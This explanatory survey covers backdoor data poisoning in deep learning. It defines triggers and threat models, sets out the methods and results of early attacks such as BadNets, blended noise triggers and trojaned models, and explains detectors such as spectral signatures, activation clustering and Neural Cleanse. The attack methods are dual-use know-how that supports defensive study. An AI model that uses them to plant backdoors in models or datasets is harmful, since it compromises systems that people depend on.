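# Backdoor data poisoning in deep learning, from visible patches to noise triggers

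## What a backdoor is and how one is measured

A backdoor, or trojan, is behaviour that an attacker plants in a neural network during training. The network handles ordinary inputs normally, but gives the output the attacker wants when an input carries a mark the attacker chose, called the trigger. In the standard example, from the 2017 attack BadNets, a traffic-sign classifier reads ordinary stop signs correctly but reports a speed limit when a stop sign has a yellow sticker on it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts BadNets as the first backdoor attack. Researchers have since planted backdoors in models for audio, text and malware detection, but most of the work is on image classifiers.

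### How a classifier picks up a planted rule

An image classifier is a function that takes in pixel values and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list. The scores depend on a very large number of adjustable values called weights, and before training they mean nothing. The trainer supplies images, each with a label giving its correct class. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the labels, and an optimiser adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of images to lower the loss. The trainer doesn't specify what a truck looks like, so the weights come to respond to anything in the pixels that helps predict the label "truck", whether that is the wheels or the grey of the road.

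Now suppose 150 of 50,000 training images have a small white square in one corner, and all 150 are labelled "truck", whatever they show. The network can fit all 150 labels by learning a single rule, that a white square means "truck", instead of memorising each image as a separate exception. The rule doesn't add any errors on the other 49,850 images, because none of them has the square.

A little probability makes this more exact. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, treat the poisoned training set as a mixture: a share ρ of the samples carries the trigger and the attacker's label, and the remaining 1 − ρ is clean. Write p(x) for the density of clean inputs at a point x and q(x) for the density of triggered ones. An ideal learner is then certain to follow the attacker's label wherever

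ρ · q(x) > (1 − ρ) · p(x).

When ρ = 0.003, triggered inputs must be about 332 times as dense as clean ones. A pattern easily meets this threshold if it never appears in ordinary photographs, but rarely does if it appears in them.

Wang and colleagues bound the error of a poisoned model on clean and triggered inputs. The bounds depend on the share of poisoned data, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of the clean data. A bigger trigger works better. For a trigger of fixed size, the best direction is the one in which the clean data vary least. If the clean data do not vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small shift in that direction is enough. This is how they explain why a trigger can be invisible to people and still work. In one of their experiments, on small colour photographs, raising the pixel value of a corner patch from 15 to 30 on a scale of 0 to 255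 increased the share of triggered images classified as the attacker's target class from 87% to 99%.

The theory covers only a constant trigger, meaning the same shift for every poisoned input, and it does not establish how small ρ can become before the attack fails. It also assumes a model flexible enough to learn two tasks at once. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* that BadNets relies on this assumption without stating it.

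### The formal definition

Let D be a clean training set of N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), an image and its label, and let f be the classifier. The attacker chooses a target label t and a trigger function T, which takes an image and returns the same image with the trigger in it. The attacker then picks a subset P of the training set and replaces each pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) in P with (T(xᵢ), t). Anyone who trains on the result minimises

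Σ (i not in P) loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + Σ (i in P) loss(f(T(xᵢ)), t).

*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) splits the loss into a sum over clean samples, which represents the task the victim wanted, and a sum over poisoned samples, which represents the attacker's task. The victim's own optimiser trains the model on both tasks.

The attacker wants the model to assign triggered inputs to t and to perform as well as before on clean inputs, because a drop in performance would reveal the attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) calls these two aims effectiveness and imperceptibility, where imperceptibility means that the model's performance on clean inputs is unchanged, not that a person cannot see the trigger. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) still gives the same two aims. An attacker who only supplies data has a harder problem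 because they cannot choose the model. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) states that the backdoor should therefore appear in *any* model trained on the poisoned set.

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker changes the labels. In the version above, the attacker relabels the poisoned images, so someone looking through the data would find a frog labeled "truck". *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) calls this dirty-label poisoning. In a clean-label attack, the altered image keeps its correct label, so an attacker whose target is "truck" has to alter pictures of trucks. NIST calls the restriction against changing labels a *label limit*.

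NIST's vocabulary differs in places from common usage. Vassilev and colleagues call the trigger a *backdoor pattern* and the attack *backdoor poisoning*, which they class as an integrity violation, an attack that makes a system produce the adversary's outputs. In their glossary, they list "trojan" as another word for the pattern itself, whereas most researchers use it for the planted behaviour. They add in the same entry that the trigger must be rare in normal use, or the backdoor will fire by accident and make users suspicious.

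### Neighbouring attacks

An adversarial example is also an altered input that a model misclassifies, and it can look just like a triggered one. Vassilev and colleagues describe researchers who fooled a classifier that nobody had tampered with by putting black and white stickers on road signs. They computed those stickers to exploit a weakness the model already had, whereas BadNets could have used any sticker, because the model learned to respond to it during training. NIST calls attacks that use adversarial examples *evasion*, and they need no access to training. Whether one pattern works on many images doesn't distinguish a backdoor from evasion, because a single "universal" perturbation can also mislead a model on most inputs.

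Targeted poisoning also tampers with training, but it has no trigger. The attacker chooses one or a few test images and arranges the training data so that the model gets exactly those wrong, without any change to them at test time. Such an attack is tied to the particular image, whereas a backdoor works on any image that carries the trigger. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested a targeted method called feature collision. It succeeded in 92% of trials in its original set-up, but in 7% when they mirrored the target image left to right.

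Some poisoning ruins a model's accuracy. NIST calls this an availability attack, and accuracy monitoring usually catches it. A backdoor doesn't change the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and it is the only attack in the NIST taxonomy that needs control of both training and test data.

### Who can plant one

**A contributor of data** controls only some of the training samples. This attacker cannot choose the architecture, the loss or the length of training, and often does not know them. It is easy to become a contributor because large datasets come from the open web. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention Open Images, with about 9 million samples, and Amazon Products, with about 233 million, and nobody inspects datasets that large by hand. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* cites effective attacks on web-scale datasets that altered only about 100 examples. Whether a contributor also controls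 labels depends on the pipeline. For instance, when someone uploads a malicious file to a virus-scanning service, the antivirus engines label it.

**A hired trainer** receives the victim's data and a description of the model the victim wants, and returns trained weights. This attacker can alter the data, labels, loss function, learning rate and code, including the code's source of randomness. The victim normally tests the returned model on data they kept back. An attack that lowers accuracy will fail this test, which is one reason the definition of a backdoor includes unchanged clean accuracy.

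**A supplier of a pre-trained model** publishes weights for others to download. NIST calls this capability *model control*, and it is the broadest of all, since the supplier can set every weight directly and need not poison any data. But the supplier does not control what users do with the model afterward. Many fine-tune it, that is, train it further on their own data, and this may weaken the backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) treats the hired trainer and the supplier together, because in both cases the victim receives a finished model and must decide whether to trust it.

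**A client in federated learning** is one of many participants who train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round the server sends out the current weights w. Client k trains on its own nₖ examples and sends back its new weights wₖ. In the plain version of the method, federated averaging, the server then computes

w_new = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ, where n = Σₖ nₖ.

If Δₖ = wₖ − w is the change that client k proposes, this is the same as

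w_new = w + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ.

A malicious client can poison its own data. It can also skip training and send any update Δₖ it likes, which gives it model control over one term of the sum but not over the other clients' terms or the formula. With ten clients of equal size, its update has a weight of one tenth. But the formula doesn't limit the size of an update, and the server never sees the data, so it has only the client's own report of nₖ. A server can cap the size of updates and add noise to their sum, as is usual in differential privacy, but this reduces accuracy to some extent.

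In all four positions, the attacker or an accomplice must still get the trigger onto an input once the model is in use. This is easy with a sticker on a road sign, but harder with a precise change to pixel values if the image comes from a camera the attacker does not control.

### Counting success

*Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model classifies correctly. It means little unless compared with the clean accuracy of a model trained the same way on unpoisoned data.

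*Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target label:

ASR = P[ f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t ].

*Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) and *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) both define ASR this way, excluding test samples from the target class. Some papers describe ASR more loosely, as a share of all attacked test samples, so their figures may not be comparable.

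The *poisoning rate* is usually the number of poisoned samples divided by the size of the whole training set, but *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) divides by the number of clean samples instead. The difference is negligible at low rates, but a training set that is 10% poisoned by the usual definition is 11.1% poisoned by the paper's.

CIFAR-10 is a public collection of small colour photographs, with 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images divided equally into ten classes. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, an attacker alters 150 of the training images. In a clean-label attack, all 150 must come from the 5,000 training images of the target class, so 3% of that class is poisoned. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks* calls this larger figure the class poisoning ratio, and it matters more than the overall rate to a defender who inspects one class at a time.

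To measure the ASR, researchers add the trigger to the 9,000 test images outside the target class. If the model assigns 8,550 of them to the target class, the ASR is 95%. Including the 1,000 target-class images would inflate the result, because even a model with no backdoor classifies most of them correctly and would score close to 10%. A clean model also has a small apparent ASR on the other 9,000 images. At 94% accuracy, it misclassifies about 540 of them, and if those mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 60 land in the target class, for an apparent ASR of 0.7%.

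### How big is the change?

A third group of measures describes how far the trigger moves an image. Let δ = T(x) − x be the list of changes to the d values that make up the image. The usual sizes are

- L1: ‖δ‖₁ = Σ |δᵢ|, the total change;
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σ δᵢ²), the straight-line distance between the two images;
- L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single value.

Image researchers also use the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. It starts from the mean squared error, MSE = (1/d) Σ δᵢ², and for pixel values between 0 and 255 it is

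PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE).

A higher PSNR means a fainter change. For random noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the MSE is about σ², so the PSNR is about 20 · log₁₀(255/σ).

The measures can rank the same two triggers in opposite orders. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in all. A 3 × 3 patch that shifts each of its 27 values by 128 changes far fewer values than a faint trigger that shifts all 3,072 by 8, up or down, but it changes each one by more.

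| Measure | Patch | Faint change everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 3,456 | 24,576 |
| L2 | 665 | 443 |
| L-infinity | 128 | 8 |
| PSNR | 26.5 dB | 30.1 dB |

The patch is about seven times smaller by L1 but sixteen times larger by L-infinity, so anyone who calls one trigger "smaller" than another needs to say which measure they are using. For images of the same format, PSNR always ranks changes in the same order as L2, because both depend only on the sum of squares. Neither accounts for where in the picture the change is, even though noise that would be invisible in grass can show plainly in a clear sky.

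Results from different papers may not be comparable even when every measure is stated. Schwarzschild and colleagues held the poisoning rate at 1%, varied the size of the dataset, and found no consistent trend in attack success, so a percentage alone does not determine an attacker's budget. They also re-ran an early clean-label backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, using 500 poisoned images in each of two set-ups. The attack succeeded in 86% of trials in roughly its original set-up, which had an L-infinity limit of 16. It succeeded in 1% of trials in their standard benchmark, which set the limit at 8, used routine training steps such as random cropping and flipping, and targeted three common architectures.

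## The first attacks, with visible triggers (2017)

Training a large image classifier in 2017 could take weeks on many processors. Few organisations could afford that, so many paid a cloud company to do the training or started from a model that someone else had published. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor in the model either way. By the end of the year, other researchers had planted backdoors without controlling the training, and without having any of the original training data.

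### BadNets

The first BadNets experiments assume the attacker is a hired trainer, who must return a network that passes the customer's accuracy test. The customer chose the architecture and would notice a second network added to detect the trigger and override the first. Gu and colleagues therefore tested whether a single ordinary network could both classify clean images correctly and respond to the trigger. They added triggered copies of some training images to the training set, gave the copies the attacker's labels, and trained the network on the result.

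They began with MNIST, a public set of handwritten digits, and a small network that reads them with 99.5% accuracy. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and the other was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked that this corner is dark in every ordinary image, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident. They tested the single-pixel trigger on all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. In every case, the network gave the attacker's chosen digit for at least 99.91% of triggered images. Its error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above the unpoisoned network's, and was sometimes slightly below it.

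Gu and colleagues also trained a network on a harder rule, reading every triggered digit *i* as *i* + 1, which requires it to recognise both the digit and the trigger. Its error rate on clean digits was 0.48%, against 0.50% for a network trained on clean data, and it failed to output *i* + 1 for only 0.56% of triggered digits. The attack succeeded with as little as 10% of the training set poisoned, which is a lot by later standards. In some runs they also had to change training settings such as the step size, which someone who only contributes data cannot do.

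Gu and colleagues ran a more realistic test on 8,612 images of US traffic signs. The network had to locate the signs and classify them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. They were added digitally and scaled to the sign, but not tilted to match its angle. The backdoored networks classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed limits, 94.2% with the bomb and 93.7% with the flower. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, respectively, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor.

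Those averages don't show the drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, from 88.3% for the network without a backdoor to 76.3% for the one with the bomb trigger. A customer who also had a network without a backdoor and compared the two class by class might have become suspicious.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This single photograph shows that a backdoor trained on digital stickers can respond to a real one, but not how reliably it does so.

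Transfer learning makes the attack harder, because the victim retrains part of the downloaded network on clean data. In the experiment, the victim kept the early layers, which pick out visual features, and retrained the last three layers from scratch to sort Swedish signs into five classes. "Speed limit" was no longer one of the classes, so the attacker could only hope to cause errors of any kind. A network without the backdoor scored 72.7% on clean Swedish signs and 70.2% on signs with the trigger, while the backdoored network scored 74.9% and 61.6%. The trigger therefore lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by about 13 points, compared with 2.5 for the other network, but the backdoored network still classified most triggered signs correctly.

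To strengthen the effect, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present, and multiplied their input weights by a constant before publishing the model. With a factor of 20, accuracy after retraining was 68.3% on clean signs and 45.1% on triggered ones. With a factor of 100, it was 59.4% and 30.8%. The 25% drop in accuracy in their abstract is for the backdoor strengthened by a factor of 20, not the original one.

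They then looked at how people obtained models. The most popular source, the Caffe Model Zoo, hosted 39 models. It linked to 22 model pages that had no checksum, a short fingerprint that lets a downloader check whether a file has been altered. One well-liked model did not match its checksum, probably because its author had forgotten to update the checksum, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) raised the same concern about companies that sell trained networks, and proposed two countermeasures, checking inputs for anomalies and retraining the network.

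### Poisoning without control of training

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who can add only a few samples to the training set and has never seen the rest of it. An employee on a data-collection team might be in this position. The victim is a face recognition system, such as one that controls entry to a building. Chen and colleagues trained a network on about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people and counted an attack as successful only if the network classified the input as the target person with more than 85% confidence.

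Their cheapest attack needed five samples. They took one photograph, made five slightly noisy copies and labelled them as somebody else. In all ten repetitions, the network misidentified the photograph and every one of 20 new noisy copies. However, this backdoor opens only for that photograph and close variants of it. To let anyone in, the attacker needs a pattern that works on any face, and Chen and colleagues' simplest way to apply one was to blend it in:

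T(x) = α · k + (1 − α) · x.

Here x is the photograph, k is an image of the pattern, and α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the blend. At α = 0.2, each pixel is 20% pattern and 80% photograph. The attacker can use a low strength in the training data, where someone might inspect the images, and a higher one when using the backdoor. With a Hello Kitty cartoon as the pattern, 115 training samples blended at α = 0.02 gave an ASR of 83% on test images blended at α = 0.2.

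The other pattern was random noise, the earliest noise-like trigger in this line of work. Chen and colleagues drew each pixel value uniformly between 0 and 255 and then blended this one noise image into every poisoned photograph. Noise of this kind has a standard deviation of about 74, so a strength of 0.2 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 15, and a strength of 0.5 about 37. They found that a blend of 0.2 left the cartoon visible as a watermark, while the noise was still hard to notice. The noise needed more strength to work, though:

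| Strength in training | Poisoned samples | ASR at test strength 0.1 | At 0.2 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 115 | 3.38% | 38.48% | 68.88% |
| 0.1 | 1,154 | 44.90% | 95.63% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 115 | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
| 0.2 | 1,154 | 14.17% | 93.15% | 100% |

With 115 samples blended at 0.2, the backdoor worked on about half of the images at that same strength, nearly all at 0.5 and almost none at 0.1. Weaker noise in training made the network more sensitive to weak noise later, as the two rows with 1,154 samples show. The exact pattern also mattered. Chen and colleagues report a success rate of zero with the wrong pattern. In the white-noise triggers of 2024 and after, by contrast, the strength of the noise activates the backdoor and the pattern can vary.

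Although 115 poisoned samples are only about 0.02% of 600,000, they make up a much larger share of the target class. The average person in the data has about 470 photographs, so an attacker who adds 115 more has supplied about a fifth of the images labeled as that person.

Blending changes the whole image, which is difficult to do to a live camera feed. Chen and colleagues therefore also used glasses as a trigger, replacing only the pixels that the glasses would cover. With medium-sized glasses, 57 samples gave an ASR of around 90%. They also blended the glasses in faintly for training, at a strength of 0.2, and used them at full strength afterwards. With 57 samples, this worked more than 90% of the time for large purple sunglasses, but only 7.25% of the time for large black-framed glasses. With 577 samples, it worked more than 90% of the time for every pair. They suggest that the sunglasses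 were easier to learn because they covered more of the area around the eyes.

Chen and colleagues then photographed five friends from five angles, in real sunglasses and in real reading glasses. To test each person, they trained the network on the real photographs of the other four and on digitally edited ones. With the sunglasses, 40 poisoned samples made the network misidentify two of the five people in every photograph, but even 200 did not achieve this for the other three. The reading glasses worked less well, but with 80 poisoned samples they fooled the network from at least one angle for every person, which may be enough for an attacker who can make several attempts.

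### A trigger built from the model's own neurons

*Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018), first released as a technical report at Purdue University in 2017, considered an attacker who downloads a public model, tampers with it and republishes it. People who publish a model often don't release its training data, so this attacker has none to poison. Liu and colleagues first tried training a face recognition model further on outside photographs with a trigger added. The backdoor then worked on 99% of the outside photographs, but on only 36% of photographs from the model's own dataset. The further training had changed the weights too little to override what the model had already learned about the people in that dataset.

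Their eventual method derives the trigger from the model. The attacker chooses only the trigger's shape and position, such as a small square or the outline of a logo. They then choose a neuron in one of the middle layers, preferring one with large incoming weights because the input can influence it more easily. If v is the neuron's output and v* is a high value that the attacker wants, they adjust the pixels inside the shape to minimise

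(v* − v)²

while leaving the weights alone. In one example this raised the neuron's output from 0 to 107. The resulting patch means nothing to a person, but the unmodified network already has a strong response to it.

The attacker makes substitute training data in a similar way. Starting from the average of many faces, they adjust the pixels until the model classifies the image as person B with high confidence. The image rarely looks like B, but it can replace B's photographs in training. The attacker makes such images for every class, then adds the trigger to a copy of each one and gives the copy the target label. They retrain the layers after the chosen neuron on both the original images, with their normal labels, to preserve the model's normal behaviour, and the triggered copies, to connect the neuron to the target.

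| Task | Drop in clean accuracy | ASR on the model's own dataset | ASR on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 2.6 points | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech recognition | 3 points | 100% | 100% |
| Age recognition | 0.2 points | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment of sentences | 3.5 points | 90.8% | 88.6% |

They also attacked a model that steers a car in a simulator, using a roadside billboard as the trigger. The car stayed on the track in normal runs and drove off it when the billboard appeared.

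The attack's success depends heavily on which neuron the trigger is built to excite. Liu and colleagues found that a trigger built to excite the target class's output directly had an ASR of 18.7% on the face model's own dataset, compared with 100% for one built from an inner neuron. The attack is also slower than they suggest. They write that it can compromise a very complex model within a day, but they report taking 5,000 minutes, or about three and a half days, just to make the training data for the face model. They used a laptop, however, so the computing time would not stop a serious attacker.

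Like Gu and colleagues, they tested whether the backdoor survives transfer learning, by retraining the last two layers of the age model to recognise gender. The retrained model scored 76.2% on normal images, close to the 76.7% of a model without the backdoor. On images with the trigger, it scored 56.0%, not much better than guessing between two classes.

### What accuracy tests miss

All of these attacks can pass the check a careful customer would have made in 2017, which was measuring accuracy on held-out images. A larger test set of ordinary images doesn't help, because it still has no yellow squares, and the customer doesn't know which of the many possible triggers to add.

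A backdoored model can even score higher than the original on a benchmark. Liu and colleagues retrained VGG16, a well-known public image classifier, with their trigger and the public dataset used to compare such models. The trojaned version scored 2.7 points higher than the original on that dataset, with an ASR of 99%. It wasn't really a better classifier, since it had trained on the images used to evaluate it, but someone choosing between the two by their published scores would have picked the trojaned one.

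Simple checks of the data did no better. Chen and colleagues considered looking for a class with suspiciously many samples, but class sizes in their clean data were already very uneven. They also removed the 5% of images farthest from the average image, which caught none of the poisoned samples from the two attacks they tried it on. A network whose early layers had trained only on clean data gave mixed results. The cartoon attack needed 1,154 poisoned samples to reach 92.70% success, but the noise attack needed only 11 to reach 99.86%.

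Liu and colleagues proposed examining how a model's wrong predictions are distributed across classes. The original face model's errors were spread almost evenly, but the trojaned model's were concentrated on the target class. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues went further and tried to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself.

### The limits of a patch

A patch is easy to learn partly because it is conspicuous, but anyone who looks at a poisoned training image can also see that a stop sign has a sticker on it and is labeled "speed limit". Making the patch fainter makes the attack less reliable. When Liu and colleagues made their face trigger 30% transparent, its attack success rate on the model's own dataset fell from 98.8% to 86.8%, and at 70% transparency it was 36.2%.

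Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* that attacks with a fixed trigger become far less effective if the trigger's location or appearance at test time differs from training. Trainers also routinely augment their images by cropping, flipping and shifting them at random. A crop can cut a corner patch out of a poisoned image, leaving a mislabelled image with no trigger. But augmentation can also help the attacker, since a network that has seen the patch in many positions may recognise it in new ones.

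When the trigger is a real object, its lighting and angle vary. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven everyday objects. They poisoned 25% of the training data and augmented it with flips, rotations and shifts. Attacks using sunglasses, dot stickers, two kinds of face tattoo and a bandana had ASRs between 94% and 100% on all three networks tested. White tape did about as well on two networks but reached only 81% on the third. Earrings reached only 58% to 85%. Wenger and colleagues attributed the earrings' lower ASRs to their position, because face recognition models rely on the centre of the face and are less sensitive to its edges.

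They describe the effect on clean accuracy as negligible, but on two of the networks the dots and tattoos reduced it from 99% or 100% to between 90% and 93%, which a victim could well notice. The 25% poisoning rate makes the attack look harder than it was. Their clean training set had only about 430 photographs, so 25% means roughly 140 poisoned ones, close to the 115 in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

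Wenger and colleagues found that a backdoor trained on digitally added objects also responded to people wearing the real ones, so an attacker may not need to photograph anyone wearing the object. Four detectors of the time, including Neural Cleanse, did not work as expected against the physical triggers. *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) still describes physical attacks as slow and laborious, with triggers that attackers pick by hand, and says that visual distortion easily disrupts digital triggers. It proposes using an object that fits naturally into each scene, so that people can see the trigger without finding it strange.

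## The first detectors (2018 to 2019)

A backdoored model passes an accuracy test, so a defender has to examine something else, and the options depend on where the model came from. A defender who collected data from strangers and trained the network still has the poisoned images, but one who hired a trainer or downloaded a model has only the finished weights, because a dishonest supplier won't hand over the poisoned data. Five defences published in 2018 and 2019 cover both situations. Spectral signatures and activation clustering look for poisoned images in the training data. Neural Cleanse searches a finished model for a trigger, STRIP checks inputs as they arrive, and fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without looking for it first.

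### Spectral signatures

For a network that has learned a backdoor, the trigger alone is enough to predict the label. The network therefore has a strong internal response to it, which should set poisoned images apart from clean images with the same label. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this difference to clean a training set. The defender needs the training data and an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, but no images known to be clean. They train a network on the suspect data and then take four steps for each class:

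1. Record the feature vector R(xᵢ) that a late layer computes for each image with that label, and subtract the class average R̄.
2. Find the direction v in which these centred vectors vary most. This is the top right singular vector of the matrix that has one centred vector in each row.
3. Give each image the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)², its squared distance from the average in that direction.
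4. Remove the images with the highest scores, taking out 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have poisoned.

The defender doesn't know the target class, so they remove images from every class and finally train a new network from scratch on the remaining data. On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 250 poisoned images, they remove 375 images from each class, or 3,750 in all, and at least 3,500 of those are clean.

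Tran and colleagues also give a condition for this to work. Let ε be the share of the class that is poisoned, and let μ_D and μ_W be the average feature vectors of its clean and poisoned images. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, the scores separate the groups whenever

‖μ_D − μ_W‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε.

For 5% poison, the right-hand side is 120σ², so the two averages must be at least √120, or about 11, standard deviations apart. Mixing two groups with different averages adds variance of ε(1 − ε)‖μ_D − μ_W‖² along the line between the averages. At the minimum distance, this is 0.0475 × 120σ² = 5.7σ². The variance within the groups is at most σ² in any direction, so the direction of greatest variance has to lie close to that line.

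The gap must be larger when there is less poison, about 24 standard deviations at 1%. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models trained on program code. It reports attacks that always succeed with 1% of the training set poisoned, although the poisoned share within one class can be higher.

The guarantee is also loose. It says only that some threshold has fewer than 5% of the clean images above it and fewer than 5% of the poisoned images below it. In a class with 4,750 clean images and 250 poisoned ones, up to 237 clean images could be above the threshold, nearly as many as there are poisoned images in the class. The experiments provide stronger evidence than the guarantee does.

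Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images. The trigger was a single pixel, a small X or a small L. On their main network, the backdoors' attack success rates (ASRs) ranged from 74% to 99.9%. The removal step caught every poisoned image in 20 of 36 runs. After retraining, the ASR was usually within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data, and clean accuracy stayed at about 92% to 93%.

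The method did worst where the backdoor was weakest, as expected, since it depends on the network having learned to amplify the trigger. It left 57 of the 250 poisoned images in the training set in the run with an ASR of 74%, and 24 in one with an ASR of 83%. The 57 images were still too few to plant the backdoor again, and the retrained network's ASR was 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a clean one. The method also failed when applied to raw pixels instead of features.

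### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) examine the same features but expect them to form two clusters. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who attacked face recognition.) Suppose a network classifies both a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker as "speed limit". It responds to the sign itself in the first case and to the sticker in the second, so its internal activations should differ.

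The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the last hidden layer's output for every training image, and sorts these outputs by class. The defender then compresses each output to ten numbers and splits each class into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of groups around their averages. K-means returns two groups even if the class is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to decide.

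The method that needs the least computation is to compare the sizes of the two groups. When 15% of a class was poisoned, the class split 15 to 85, while clean classes split no more unevenly than 30 to 70. The method fails when more of the class is poisoned. A class of warning signs that was 30% poisoned split 29 to 71, about the same as the most uneven clean classes.

The silhouette score measures how well two groups fit the data, and a high score suggests that the class contains two kinds of image. Clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11, and poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33. Chen and colleagues write that poisoned classes consistently scored higher than the same classes without poison, but the warning-sign class scored 0.09 with and without poison.

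The most reliable test, which also takes the most computation, is to train another network without the suspicious group and have it classify the images in that group. The new network should give clean images the label they already had and poisoned images the label of their true class. Chen and colleagues divide the number of images that get their old label by the number that get the most common other label. This ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned groups and at least 3.54 for clean ones.

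"Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering" reports tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews. In the reviews, the trigger was the made-up signature "travelerthehorse" at the end of a positive review labelled as negative. Activation clustering separated poisoned from clean samples with 99.97% accuracy on the digits and 100% on the other two, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels of the digits. It still worked when the digits 7, 8 and 9 were merged into one class, which could have split by digit instead of by poisoning. Further training on the poisoned images with their correct labels repaired the digit model after 14 passes over those images, compared with 80 passes over the full data to retrain from scratch.

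In all of these experiments, the attacker poisoned roughly 10% or more of the target class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* reports that poisoned and clean features don't separate well when the trigger is subtler, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Tran and colleagues removed single-pixel backdoors from that dataset, however. Their method may have an advantage because it measures images along a single direction, where a small but consistent shift can stand out even if it barely changes the overall distances between images.

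*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that silhouette scores did not distinguish sets of clean images from sets that also contained triggered ones, and many clean sets had high scores. This test was harder than the original because the triggers exploited weaknesses in unpoisoned models.

### Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse, by Wang and colleagues, requires the trained model, some correctly labelled clean images and enough computing power to run an optimisation for every class, but not the poisoned data. Making an ordinary model classify every image as "truck" should require a large change to the images, but if "truck" is the target of a backdoor, a small patch is enough. The defender therefore looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign images to each class.

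A candidate trigger has two parts. The mask m gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the pixel alone and 1 replaces it completely. The pattern Δ gives the replacement colours. Applied to an image x, they produce

A(x, m, Δ) = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ,

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. For each class t, the defender adjusts m and Δ, but not the model f, to minimise

loss(f(A(x, m, Δ)), t) + λ · ‖m‖₁

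over the clean images. The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to t. The second is the sum of the mask values, which for a mask of zeros and ones is the number of pixels replaced. The weight λ sets the balance between the two, and Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the trigger worked on more than 99% of the images.

The defender now has one mask size per class and needs to know whether any is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD), the median of the distances between each value and the overall median. The anomaly index of a class is

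|mask size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD).

The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class is suspicious if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. Here is the calculation for ten invented mask sizes:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 52 | 61 | 58 | 70 | 66 | 12 | 75 | 63 | 49 | 64 |
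| Distance from median | 10 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 50 | 13 | 1 | 13 | 2 |
| Anomaly index | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.2 |

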